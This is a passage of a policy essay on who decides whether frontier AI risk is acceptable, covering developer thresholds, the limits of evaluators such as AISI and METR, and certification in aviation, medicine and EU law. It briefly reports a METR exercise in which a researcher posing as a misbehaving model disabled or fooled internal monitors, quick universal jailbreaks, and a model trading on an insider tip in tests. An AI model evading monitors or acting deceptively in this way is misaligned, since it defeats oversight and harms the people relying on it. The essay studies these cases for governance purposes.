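"Low" also combines a description with a judgement. Philosophers call such terms thick concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "dangerous technology", which describes a technology's possible effects and also condemns them. "Low risk" similarly describes and approves. When a measurement body agrees with a developer that a risk is "low", it may mean only that the probability is small, while readers think it has approved the model. A rough range, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000", would avoid most of this confusion without claiming much precision.

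### Separating assessment from management

American regulators needed a practical way to handle this philosophical dispute. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the federal government, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. It asked agencies to distinguish clearly between risk assessment, which estimates a harm, and risk management, which weighs that estimate against costs and other concerns to choose a policy. Assessors would find out whether a chemical can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose, and how much of the chemical people are exposed to, then combine the answers to describe the risk.

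The council did not want to move the two jobs into separate organisations. It recognised that assessors often have to choose between assumptions when science cannot settle which is right, as with the safe dose of dioxin, and recommended that agencies write guidelines for these choices in advance. Like Levi's professional standards, such guidelines make it harder for assessors to choose an assumption to get the answer they want in a particular case.

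Later reports from the council kept the distinction but brought the two activities closer together. *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommended that officials and the people affected help frame the question from the beginning, since a technically sound assessment is of little use if it doesn't inform a decision that someone has to make. *Science and Decisions* (2009) recommended that assessors start with the decision-maker's options, so that they could compare the risks of each. It also warned that managers must not steer the results towards their preferred option.

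Douglas went further in a 1998 dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, concluding that nobody can claim risk assessment is free of values and that the process has to change to allow for this. Her dioxin example supports the first point, but it may not defeat the council's distinction, which can be useful even if assessors make some value judgements. Classifying a doubtful slide is a much smaller decision than choosing how many cancers a country should tolerate, and assessors can report how they classified the slides.

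Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, argues that social choices belong to society, so advisers should state the values they use as separate premises, without committing themselves to them, and work out several sets of policies for different social goals. A measurement body could apply this to the release example by reporting that an estimate of 0.1 per cent supports release for anyone who puts the loss at less than 1,000 times the benefit, and opposes it for anyone who puts the loss higher. Readers could use this result without sharing the body's values, though they would still have to trust its estimate.

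### Thresholds as decisions made in advance

AI developers usually make this judgement less visibly. When a developer promises to add protections once a model reaches a certain ability, it accepts the risk from weaker models without those protections. To choose that threshold, it needs some idea of how risk grows with ability, and it must decide how much risk is too much.

Suppose that each hour of a model's time horizon adds 0.001 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. A cautious person who accepts a 0.01 per cent chance would set the threshold at ten hours, and a bolder person who accepts 1 per cent would set it at 1,000. If horizons double every four months, a developer would reach the second threshold about 27 months after the first. The two people agree about how dangerous each model is, but a reader who saw only their thresholds might think they had a technical disagreement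 about AI.

Making the judgement early helps because the developer does not yet have a finished model and customers waiting for it. The developer can also plan its tests around the threshold. Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels for misuse, for AI research and for misalignment, with an alert threshold below each one. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that these categories do not cover combinations, such as a malicious user working with a misaligned model.

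The disadvantage is that the developer has to choose the threshold when it knows least about the models that will reach it. The hardest judgement may also remain after a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after saying it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical level for cyber security, so somebody had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

In some other fields, a public authority sets the limit. Douglas reported in 2000 that for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, American agencies put the acceptable lifetime risk of cancer at one in a million. If 340 million people were exposed at that level, about 340 would get cancer as a result. People may disagree with that limit, but it is public, and the companies that make the chemicals cannot change it. AI developers mostly choose their own thresholds and also decide whether a model has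 crossed one. Who makes that second decision matters in close cases, such as METR's finding about automated research at Anthropic.

### When the developer moves the threshold

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in early 2026. Earlier versions set fixed safety levels, each with its own protections. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3.0 instead requires Anthropic to provide analysis and a strong argument that the risk is under control. It also stopped covering nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and cyber operations, although OpenAI and Google still treated cyber security as a core category.

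thezvi is a severe critic of the change. In that account, outsiders valued the old levels because they tied Anthropic's hands. The company would have to do what it had promised even when this became expensive, or at least admit that it had not. Under version 3.0 Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a good argument, and it can change the policy at any time, so thezvi concludes that the policy rests mainly on trust. The policy does contain some checks. Anthropic has to publish regular risk reports, and on large advances in capability its chief executive, its board and others within its governance have points at which they can say no. All of them belong to the company's own structure, however.

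A developer can have good reasons to move a threshold, such as learning that an ability is less dangerous than it had thought or that its test for that ability no longer works. In the invented case, a developer that moves its threshold from 10 to 100 hours might have found evidence that the risk per hour is only a tenth of what it believed, or it might have decided to tolerate ten times as much risk. Testers can examine only the first reason, so a developer that changes a threshold should say which one applies. People will naturally be suspicious if the change comes just as the developer's models approach the old limit, and giving an outside body power over the threshold could remove some of that suspicion.

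Anthropic's main argument for flexibility is that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on with weak ones. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent if Anthropic releases a model and 0.095 per cent if it holds back, because rivals will release similar models anyway. The release then adds only 0.005 percentage points of risk. Even the cautious person would expect the added harm to be half the benefit, and would deploy.

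But every developer can make the same calculation. If they all do, they all release, and the total risk stays at 0.1 per cent, ten times what the cautious person would accept. That person can consistently approve each release and still object to that total. Whether the industry should take the risk is therefore a separate decision that no single developer can make. Version 3.0 partly reflects this by listing what Anthropic will do alone separately from what it thinks everyone should have to do. thezvi objects that if the second list describes what safety requires, a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough.

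Google DeepMind has said that deciding whether a harm counts as severe "is the purview of society". The outside reviewers of its safety case replied that, until society reaches a consensus, DeepMind has to state what scale of harm the case covers. They also noted that the company had not justified leaving out less severe harms.

The reviewers seem right about this. A claim that a model cannot cause severe harm has no definite meaning until somebody defines severe harm, and DeepMind could have adopted a provisional definition without claiming the right to settle the matter. Society also needs a body, such as a legislature or regulator, to act for it. Until such a body sets a limit, the company decides in practice whenever it deploys a model. DeepMind had identified several important weaknesses in its safety case but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that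 DeepMind found the remaining risks acceptable, although it had neither estimated them nor explained why anyone should accept them.

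## Why do some measurement bodies decline to say that a system is safe?

Two of the best-known organisations that test AI models say openly that they do not certify or audit what they test, although testers may seem well placed to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Such organisations know the evidence better than almost anyone outside the companies, and some belong to governments. Their reasons for declining concern not only the state of the science but also their authority and the terms on which developers give them access.

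### What the bodies say and what they publish

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested 16 models by its first anniversary in November 2024. In *Our First Year*, its director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote that these tests were not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses the safety of a particular model. In *Early lessons*, also from 2024, the institute gave a scientific reason, which better tests would remove. It thought the field was "too nascent" for outside tests to give confident assurances that a system is safe. Ilott and Leung also wrote that the companies are "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models", a reason that would remain even if tests improved.

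The British government has since described the institute's work in similar terms. In a December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presented AISI's report on AI trends as data for decision makers, "not intended to make policy recommendations".

METR wrote in 2024 that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and called that work informal pilots or research collaborations. It had signed non-disclosure agreements, had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and knew of no formal expectation that its findings would affect the decision to release. METR has since published conclusions about the size of a risk, but it still describes its purpose as giving the public, governments and companies the evidence to make their own decisions.

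In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Its agreements with developers cover research and testing, before and after release, and focus mainly on national security. Apollo Research, which built the insider-trading test, measures how often models misbehave.

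| Type of output | Examples |
|---|---|
| Score | AISI: GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs. Apollo Research: a model traded on an insider tip 70 per cent of the time. CAISI: more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. |
| Threshold finding | METR: GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. AISI: its results support a Critical rating in cyber security for both Astra models. |
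| Risk conclusion | METR: Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. |
| Deployment advice | AISI: feedback on weak safeguards, which a developer can use to improve them. |
| Certificate | AISI says that its tests are not certificates. METR says that it did not audit GPT-4 or Claude. |

A finding about a threshold can come very close to a verdict. OpenAI has attached consequences to its Critical level, so METR's finding that Sol was below that level meant that those consequences did not apply. OpenAI, which had written the rule, drew that conclusion from METR's finding.

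### Methods that are too new

In 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that a gold standard for release decisions would include clearly defined thresholds for risk and capability, and that governments should have a significant role in setting them. It therefore did not reject verdicts in principle. It wanted eventually to fix in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold, but had only begun that work.

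Two years later, evaluators were still cautious. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, calling the evaluation of agents and groups of agents "a mess" because each adds new sources of variation to the results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test settings. But Mallen also saw fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue long-term goals, so the methods can support some reassuring conclusions.

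Immature methods also weaken a "safe" verdict much more than a "not safe" verdict, so tests that can't support the first may still support the second. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models pose an unacceptable risk, and that a body's tests catch 12 of them without any false alarms. If the body certified the other 88 models as safe, 8 of those certificates, or one in eleven, would be wrong, but all 12 of its "not safe" verdicts would be right.

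A defender of AISI could reply that a successful attack on a practice network shows only what a model can do, and that whether the risk is unacceptable also depends on the safeguards and on how much harm people will tolerate. That is a good reply, but better science would not change who has the authority to decide how much harm is tolerable.

### A job that nobody has given them

AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Ilott and Leung say governments can use its results to decide "if, when and how to intervene". An AISI official who announced that a risk was too high for the country would be making a judgment that ministers and parliament normally make.

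The American arrangements are also voluntary. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The White House finalised its framework for these tests in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In late September the president and leading AI executives signed an accord in which the companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but it did not specify how the reviews should work.

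A body can give an opinion on a release without having the legal power to stop it. METR, which has no more authority than AISI, publishes conclusions about risk. If an adviser says "we would not release this model", ministers and developers can still ignore the advice. The adviser could even avoid choosing between values by giving separate advice for different social goals, as Carrier proposed.

This answers the argument about authority fairly well for a nonprofit, but less well for a government institute. An official statement that a product is unsafe could drive away its maker's customers even if it had no legal force. The maker could reasonably ask for published criteria and a way to appeal, and a body that works by voluntary agreement may have neither.

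Some developers say they want governments to do more of this work. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI called in June 2026 for independent audits and mandatory testing by CAISI before release, arguing that democratic governments should make decisions about AI safety. The Decoder suspects that business interests also played a part, because compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and might shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

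### Four days with a model

In 2024 METR also said that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Its staff tested GPT-4 while they were still part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model but not the final one, and did not let them train the model further. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that they would need both kinds of access before anyone could reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities.

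Evaluators still have little time. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, then received only four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. The AI Security Institute's planning figures from 2024 allow one or two weeks for even a light round of automated tests, including quality checks and a report. Expert red-teaming and studies with human volunteers can take several weeks.

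AISI's access depends on the American government as well as the companies. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. That month AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Claude Mythos 5.1. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

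A body that has too little time to judge a model can say so and explain why, instead of staying silent or publishing only a score. SecureBio's disclosure comes close to this. A developer that disliked such announcements would have a reason to allow more time, but it could also invite a less demanding tester next time, since nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model without its permission. Of the 15 evaluations listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR did 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download.

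Evaluators can say more when they have better access. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. A tester with only the public version of a model could not have discovered this. Yet METR did not say whether Anthropic should deploy its models, so lack of access cannot be the only reason evaluators decline to give verdicts.

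### Who controls the report

METR did not want readers to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block some of the conclusions. METR was free to publish anything based only on public information, and it had an informal understanding that OpenAI's communications and legal staff would check the text only for confidential material. But that understanding would not have helped much if OpenAI had decided to use its legal right.

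Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people who knew about the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one company might take its secrets to a rival. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. By then more than 200 researchers had signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to the companies and be protected from retaliation.

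Anthropic has since explained its terms, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes as three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge this |
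| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic has given six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, though not to customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they conclude about its risks, incidents and practices.

METR published a proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR wants to use this access to study three things at each company: internal incidents and whether training may be hiding signs of worse misalignment; whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught; and how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities. Even with these terms, METR would produce conclusions about risk, or evidence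 for them, and would not decide whether a developer may release a model.

If developers can veto the publication of a body's verdicts, the published verdicts can be misleading. Suppose a body tests 20 models and objects to 10. If the developers block every unfavourable report, the public sees 10 favourable reports, just as if the body had tested only 10 models and found nothing wrong.

But a developer's veto distorts risk conclusions in the same way, and METR has published risk conclusions under contracts that allowed a veto. Secrecy also doesn't explain why an evaluator should withhold the verdict in particular. "We advise against release" reveals nothing about how a model works, so a developer could redact every number in the report and leave that sentence in. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, as they already do where Anthropic has redacted METR's evidence about automated research.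 If a contract lets the developer block the conclusion itself, the remedy is a better contract, and METR now seems to have one with Anthropic.

### Staying on good terms

The need for good relations with companies shaped METR's pilot report on four developers. METR was relatively reluctant to object to redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is a drawback for a minister or customer who wants to know which company is more careful. METR stands by its conclusions. The companies saw a draft of the industry-wide report a week before publication but could not veto it.

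Similar pressures affected METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to Reuters, they planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that OpenAI's edits had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

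Evaluators disagree about whether they should be paid. METR takes no money from AI companies, but has said that free use of their models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff and disclosed that some people on one project had close personal relationships with employees. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in more established industries. Neither policy makes an evaluator independent, because any evaluator can lose access to the models, and a paid one can also lose a customer. Robin Bloomfield, a reviewer of DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

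Verdicts could increase the pressure on evaluators that depend on developers, because a "no" would harm a developer much more than a critical paragraph would. But a report is easier to soften than a "no". An evaluator can change the emphasis and tone of 50 pages and sincerely believe that the conclusions are intact, whereas an evaluator that changes a "no" to a "yes" knows what it has done. Dependence on developers is therefore a good reason to be wary of everything an evaluator publishes, including its risk conclusions, but a weaker reason for an evaluator to publish risk conclusions without a verdict.

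### When readers assume an endorsement

METR wrote its 2024 statement because people were confused about whether it was an auditor. A formal verdict would probably make that confusion worse, because it would reach many people who never read its conditions. It would also lose important detail. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research in May, it accepted the conclusion but not the argument, and a certificate would have recorded only that it agreed.

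Critics answer that a developer gets much of the benefit of an endorsement anyway. System cards often mention outside tests, and a reader who sees AISI's or METR's name there may assume that these bodies would have objected if they had found something wrong. That assumption can be reasonable. In the example with 100 models, suppose the body publishes its 12 objections and says nothing about the other 88 models. The chance that a model poses an unacceptable risk is 20 per cent before the tests, but only about 9 per cent if the body has tested it and not objected. The body's silence is therefore in effect a weak certificate for each of the 88 models, although the body has not vouched for any of them.

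AISI's policy of never endorsing a model avoids this only in part. Because AISI publishes alarming results, such as Zero Energy, people may be reassured when it publishes nothing alarming about a model. This should not reassure them much, because AISI cannot release all its results, many of which contain sensitive material, according to Ilott and Leung. Withholding results limits how far the institute can provide the "publicly accountable evaluations" promised in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*.

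Evaluators could reduce the confusion by stating how long they had with each model, what they did not test and whether they were free to object. AEF-1 already covers the conditions of an evaluation and conflicts of interest. Evaluators could also require developers to include these disclosures wherever they name the evaluator. NPR notes that system cards can currently give little detail about how the results were obtained.

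### Leaving the decision to the developer

ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Narayan, in an October 2026 speech, told AI companies not to release a system if they "can't adequately control the risks". That leaves each company to decide what is adequate. When neither a measurement body nor a regulator gives a verdict, the developer alone decides whether the system is safe enough to release.

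The bodies can reply that they inform the people who do have authority, but this is convincing only if those people can act on the information. Neither Britain nor the United States has a general system for approving AI models before release.

Testing can still make models safer. AISI works with companies to strengthen their models' safeguards, and companies might share less with a body that could declare their products unsafe. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safeguards, in one model and several hours, about 40 times as long, in the next generation. But the department is responsible for AISI, and the figure does not show how much of the improvement was due to the institute.

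Measurement bodies also make a judgement when they choose what to test. The AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it concentrated on risks with the greatest potential for harm and on areas where government has special expertise, such as national security. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank that studies data and AI, objects in *Safety first?* (2024) that current methods favour some risks over others and are particularly bad at assessing effects on minority communities.

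The criticism is fair, but it supports AISI's refusal to call a model safe. If AISI gave a verdict based on its chosen tests, "safe" would mean "safe in the areas AISI examined", and people harmed in other ways might find that officials had already cleared the product. Choosing the tests is also a smaller judgement than deciding that the risk is acceptable, provided AISI tells readers what it left out.

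### The case for powers to block a release

The Ada Lovelace Institute agreed with AISI that evaluations cannot determine whether an AI system is safe. After speaking to dozens of specialists, it gave three reasons. First, companies can game tests by training on the questions or choosing favourable ones. Second, they can give testers one version of a model and the public another. Third, safety depends on where people use a system, and regulators can't predict how people will use a general-purpose model as well as they can for a new drug or an aircraft engine.

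The think tank nevertheless wanted AISI and the regulators of particular industries to have more power. It proposed that the law force companies to hand over models, training data and documents, and let these bodies block models and products that appear too unsafe. It compared this to medicine, where companies help develop the standards but a regulator makes the final decision on whether a drug goes on sale. It noted that such regulatory systems typically cost more than £100 million a year, so the industry might have to pay fees. A longer report that summer, described in UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*, also recommended certification schemes to support third-party evaluation.

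Letting a body block products based on tests that cannot establish safety can make sense, partly because the same tests can reveal danger. It also depends on who has the burden of proof. A drug company has to show that its product works and that the benefits outweigh the risks, so doubt delays the sale. If AI developers had the same burden, immature science would be a reason to delay a release instead of a reason for the evaluator to withhold a verdict.

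The disadvantage is that harmless models would be delayed too, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a powerful general-purpose model is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes easing this problem by having specialist regulators test products in particular uses. A health regulator can say what a hospital needs from a diagnostic system and which errors would be intolerable. That approach would not work for a model that helps criminals break into networks. The harm there is not tied to any approved product, so someone would still have to decide about the model itself.

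British law has changed little since then. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung expected the government to put AISI on a statutory footing. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed five tests for an AI bill, including who decides what "safe AI" means and how the government could know whether a system is safe to deploy. No government bill had appeared by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. ITPro's *Reports* describes how Narayan had said in August that the government would consider compulsory testing before deployment if necessary. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the plans he announced in October contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

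Access to models has changed more than the law has. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI their latest models before release. It suggested making access a condition of doing business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. That might persuade a reluctant company, but it would be less effective if the US government had asked the company to keep a model in the United States. The company might then release the model later in Britain, or not at all.

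A power to block releases would also force AISI to give verdicts. If the institute tested a model it could block and then allowed its release, it would have judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it issued a certificate.

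## What do bodies that issue verdicts actually certify?

Regulators already give verdicts on aircraft and medicines, although nobody can prove that an airliner or a drug is harmless. They can do so because the law specifies what they must judge and allows them to revise their verdicts later.

### Aircraft: a target that nobody measures

American and European aviation rules require each catastrophic failure to be extremely improbable, which official guidance puts at less than one in a billion flight hours. The figure comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Officials wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all the systems together one serious accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed, without much basis, that an airliner has about 100 possible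 catastrophic failures, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

Engineers can use tests and service records to estimate how often a pump fails, and then work out how often two pumps would fail together. They cannot do this for software, because Butler and Finelli calculated that testing it long enough to observe such a low rate is impractical. Unlike a pump, software doesn't wear out, and fails when it meets a situation that its programmers handled wrongly.

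Regulators therefore accept evidence about how people designed and checked the software. The usual standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could do. The highest level has 71 objectives, 30 of which require checking by someone independent of the author. The developer must trace every requirement to code and tests. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if reverse thrust may engage only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, that takes at least three tests: one with both conditions true, and two with only one of them true.

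Meeting all 71 objectives does not establish a failure rate. The main reason to trust the method is that software written this way has a good record in service. That record depended on engineers getting the requirements right. The United States certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 with software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would correct this within seconds. Two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet in March 2019. American officials let it fly again 20 months later, after Boeing changed the software. The certificate had been wrong, but the authorities could learn from crash investigations and withdraw their approval.

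### Medicines: approval for a stated use

A drug regulator approves a medicine for particular patients, at a particular dose, if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. In the early 1960s an official at the US Food and Drug Administration held up an application to sell thalidomide as a sedative, and the company dropped the application after the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Thalidomide was just as dangerous in 1998, but the agency approved it that year for a different use, treating a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

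The manufacturer pays the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee of more than $4 million for a typical new drug. Trials before approval seldom include more than a few thousand people, so regulators expect to miss rare harms and keep collecting reports once the drug is on sale. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In 2004, a trial with about 2,600 patients found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among those taking Vioxx as among those taking a placebo. Its maker then withdrew the drug, which millions of people had already used.

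### Laboratories measure and certifiers decide

Testing and certifying ordinary products are separate jobs under international standards. ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence of testing laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services.

Suppose a standard limits a kettle's handle to 60 degrees, and a laboratory measures 59.4 degrees, with an uncertainty of 0.8 degrees either way. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory can report this result without a verdict. If the customer wants to know whether the kettle passes, the laboratory must also apply a decision rule for handling the uncertainty. The kettle passes under a lenient rule because 59.4 is below 60, but fails under a strict one because the true temperature could be as high as 60.2.

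A certification body uses evaluation results to decide whether to grant a certificate. ISO/IEC 17065 requires that the people who make this decision took no part in the evaluation. The body can later suspend or withdraw the certificate. One company may both evaluate and certify if it keeps the two activities separate.

Neither the laboratory nor the certifier has to decide how hot a kettle's handle may be, because the kettle standard already sets the limit at 60 degrees. METR and the AI Security Institute do work much like a laboratory's, but nobody has set such a limit for most of the risks they study. A certifier of AI models would have to set the limits as well as apply them.

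### Six conditions for a verdict

| Condition | Aircraft and medicines | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Approval covers stated flying conditions, or stated patients and doses | Users choose the task |
| Stable product | Makers need approval for important changes | Developers change models, tools and safeguards within weeks |
| Agreed standard | Public authorities set the test | Developers mostly set their own thresholds |
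| Legal authority | Nobody may sell the product without approval | Britain and the United States have no general approval system |
| Incident data | Investigators study crashes, and doctors report side effects | Developers hold most of the records |
| Liability | Makers can owe compensation for harm | The law is less settled, and the worst harms would exceed any company's means |

Legislators could fairly quickly supply legal authority and a duty to report incidents, but liability is harder. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume somebody can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody could pay for a catastrophe, so the piece calls for licensing and testing to come first.

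The first two conditions depend on how people build and use the technology. Certifying one fixed version of a model for one use would meet both, but it would not cover criminal misuse, and neither would the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan for specialist regulators.

Aviation's reliance on process evidence also does not transfer easily to AI. Reviewers of flight software can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but a language model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can trace a requirement such as "never help with a cyberattack" to particular weights. An inspector can still check whether a company trained, tested and guarded its model as it said it would. But good company practice is weaker evidence about a model's behaviour than good engineering practice is about a flight computer's.

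### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk based on its intended use, such as ranking job applicants or identifying people by their faces. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a procedure the Act calls conformity assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 43* lets providers assess their own systems in most cases. Of the uses that the EU AI Act lists, only biometrics can require assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that national authorities have designated to check products. Providers of biometric systems may still assess themselves if they have fully applied official standards. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing checks.

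Under the self-assessment described in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider confirms that its own quality system complies, then examines its own technical documents and development process. The provider must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the Act sets no limit on how much risk that can be. The resulting declaration is mostly about process, and it comes from the company that wants to sell the system.

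These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by those dates are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The Act handles later changes much as aviation does. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

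When one company makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the regulation also makes the EU's AI Office responsible for any outside assessment the system needs. The office delegates the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. The assessment can keep the system off the market, and the office can later order it withdrawn or recalled.

None of this certifies a general-purpose model itself. Developers of those models have separate duties, and under the regulation, following a code of practice does not create a legal presumption that they have met those duties.

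### Audits with graded assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose private auditors for the companies that build the most capable models. An auditor would check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including security and internal use of models. An audit of this scope might have caught Anthropic's missing filters.

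Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. They recommend Level 1, the best of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers, and want the leading companies to reach Level 2 soon. Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

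The levels describe how confident a reader can be in the auditor's findings. A Level 2 audit could conclude, with good evidence, that a company's safeguards are poor. But customers may well mistake "Level 2" for a safety grade.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state their assumptions and to expire automatically when any assumption no longer holds. They have not settled who should pay. They warn that companies may shop around for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the paper's many contributors work for firms that could gain business from more auditing, such as the certification company UL Solutions, though contributors did not have to endorse every claim.

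An auditor of this kind can publish an adverse conclusion but cannot stop a release. The proposal relies on others, such as insurers, government buyers and regulators, to act on the audit. It also recommends creating a body to supervise auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. This body would be modelled on the board that oversees auditors of American public companies.

### Licensed private verifiers

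California's original plan went much further than the law it passed. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original bill would have given developers immunity from civil claims for harm caused by a model that a designated private body had certified. A mistaken certificate would have left victims worse off than no certificate, because they could not have sued.

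The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no such immunity. It requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but developers do not have to hire one. A developer may pay market rates for an assessment, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. In court, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. The law also says that the state is not endorsing any AI system, so California is vouching only for the competence of auditors. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

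Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists SB 315 in Illinois and a Virginia measure on verification organisations among the laws enacted in other states. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes independent audits as the main distinguishing feature of SB 315.

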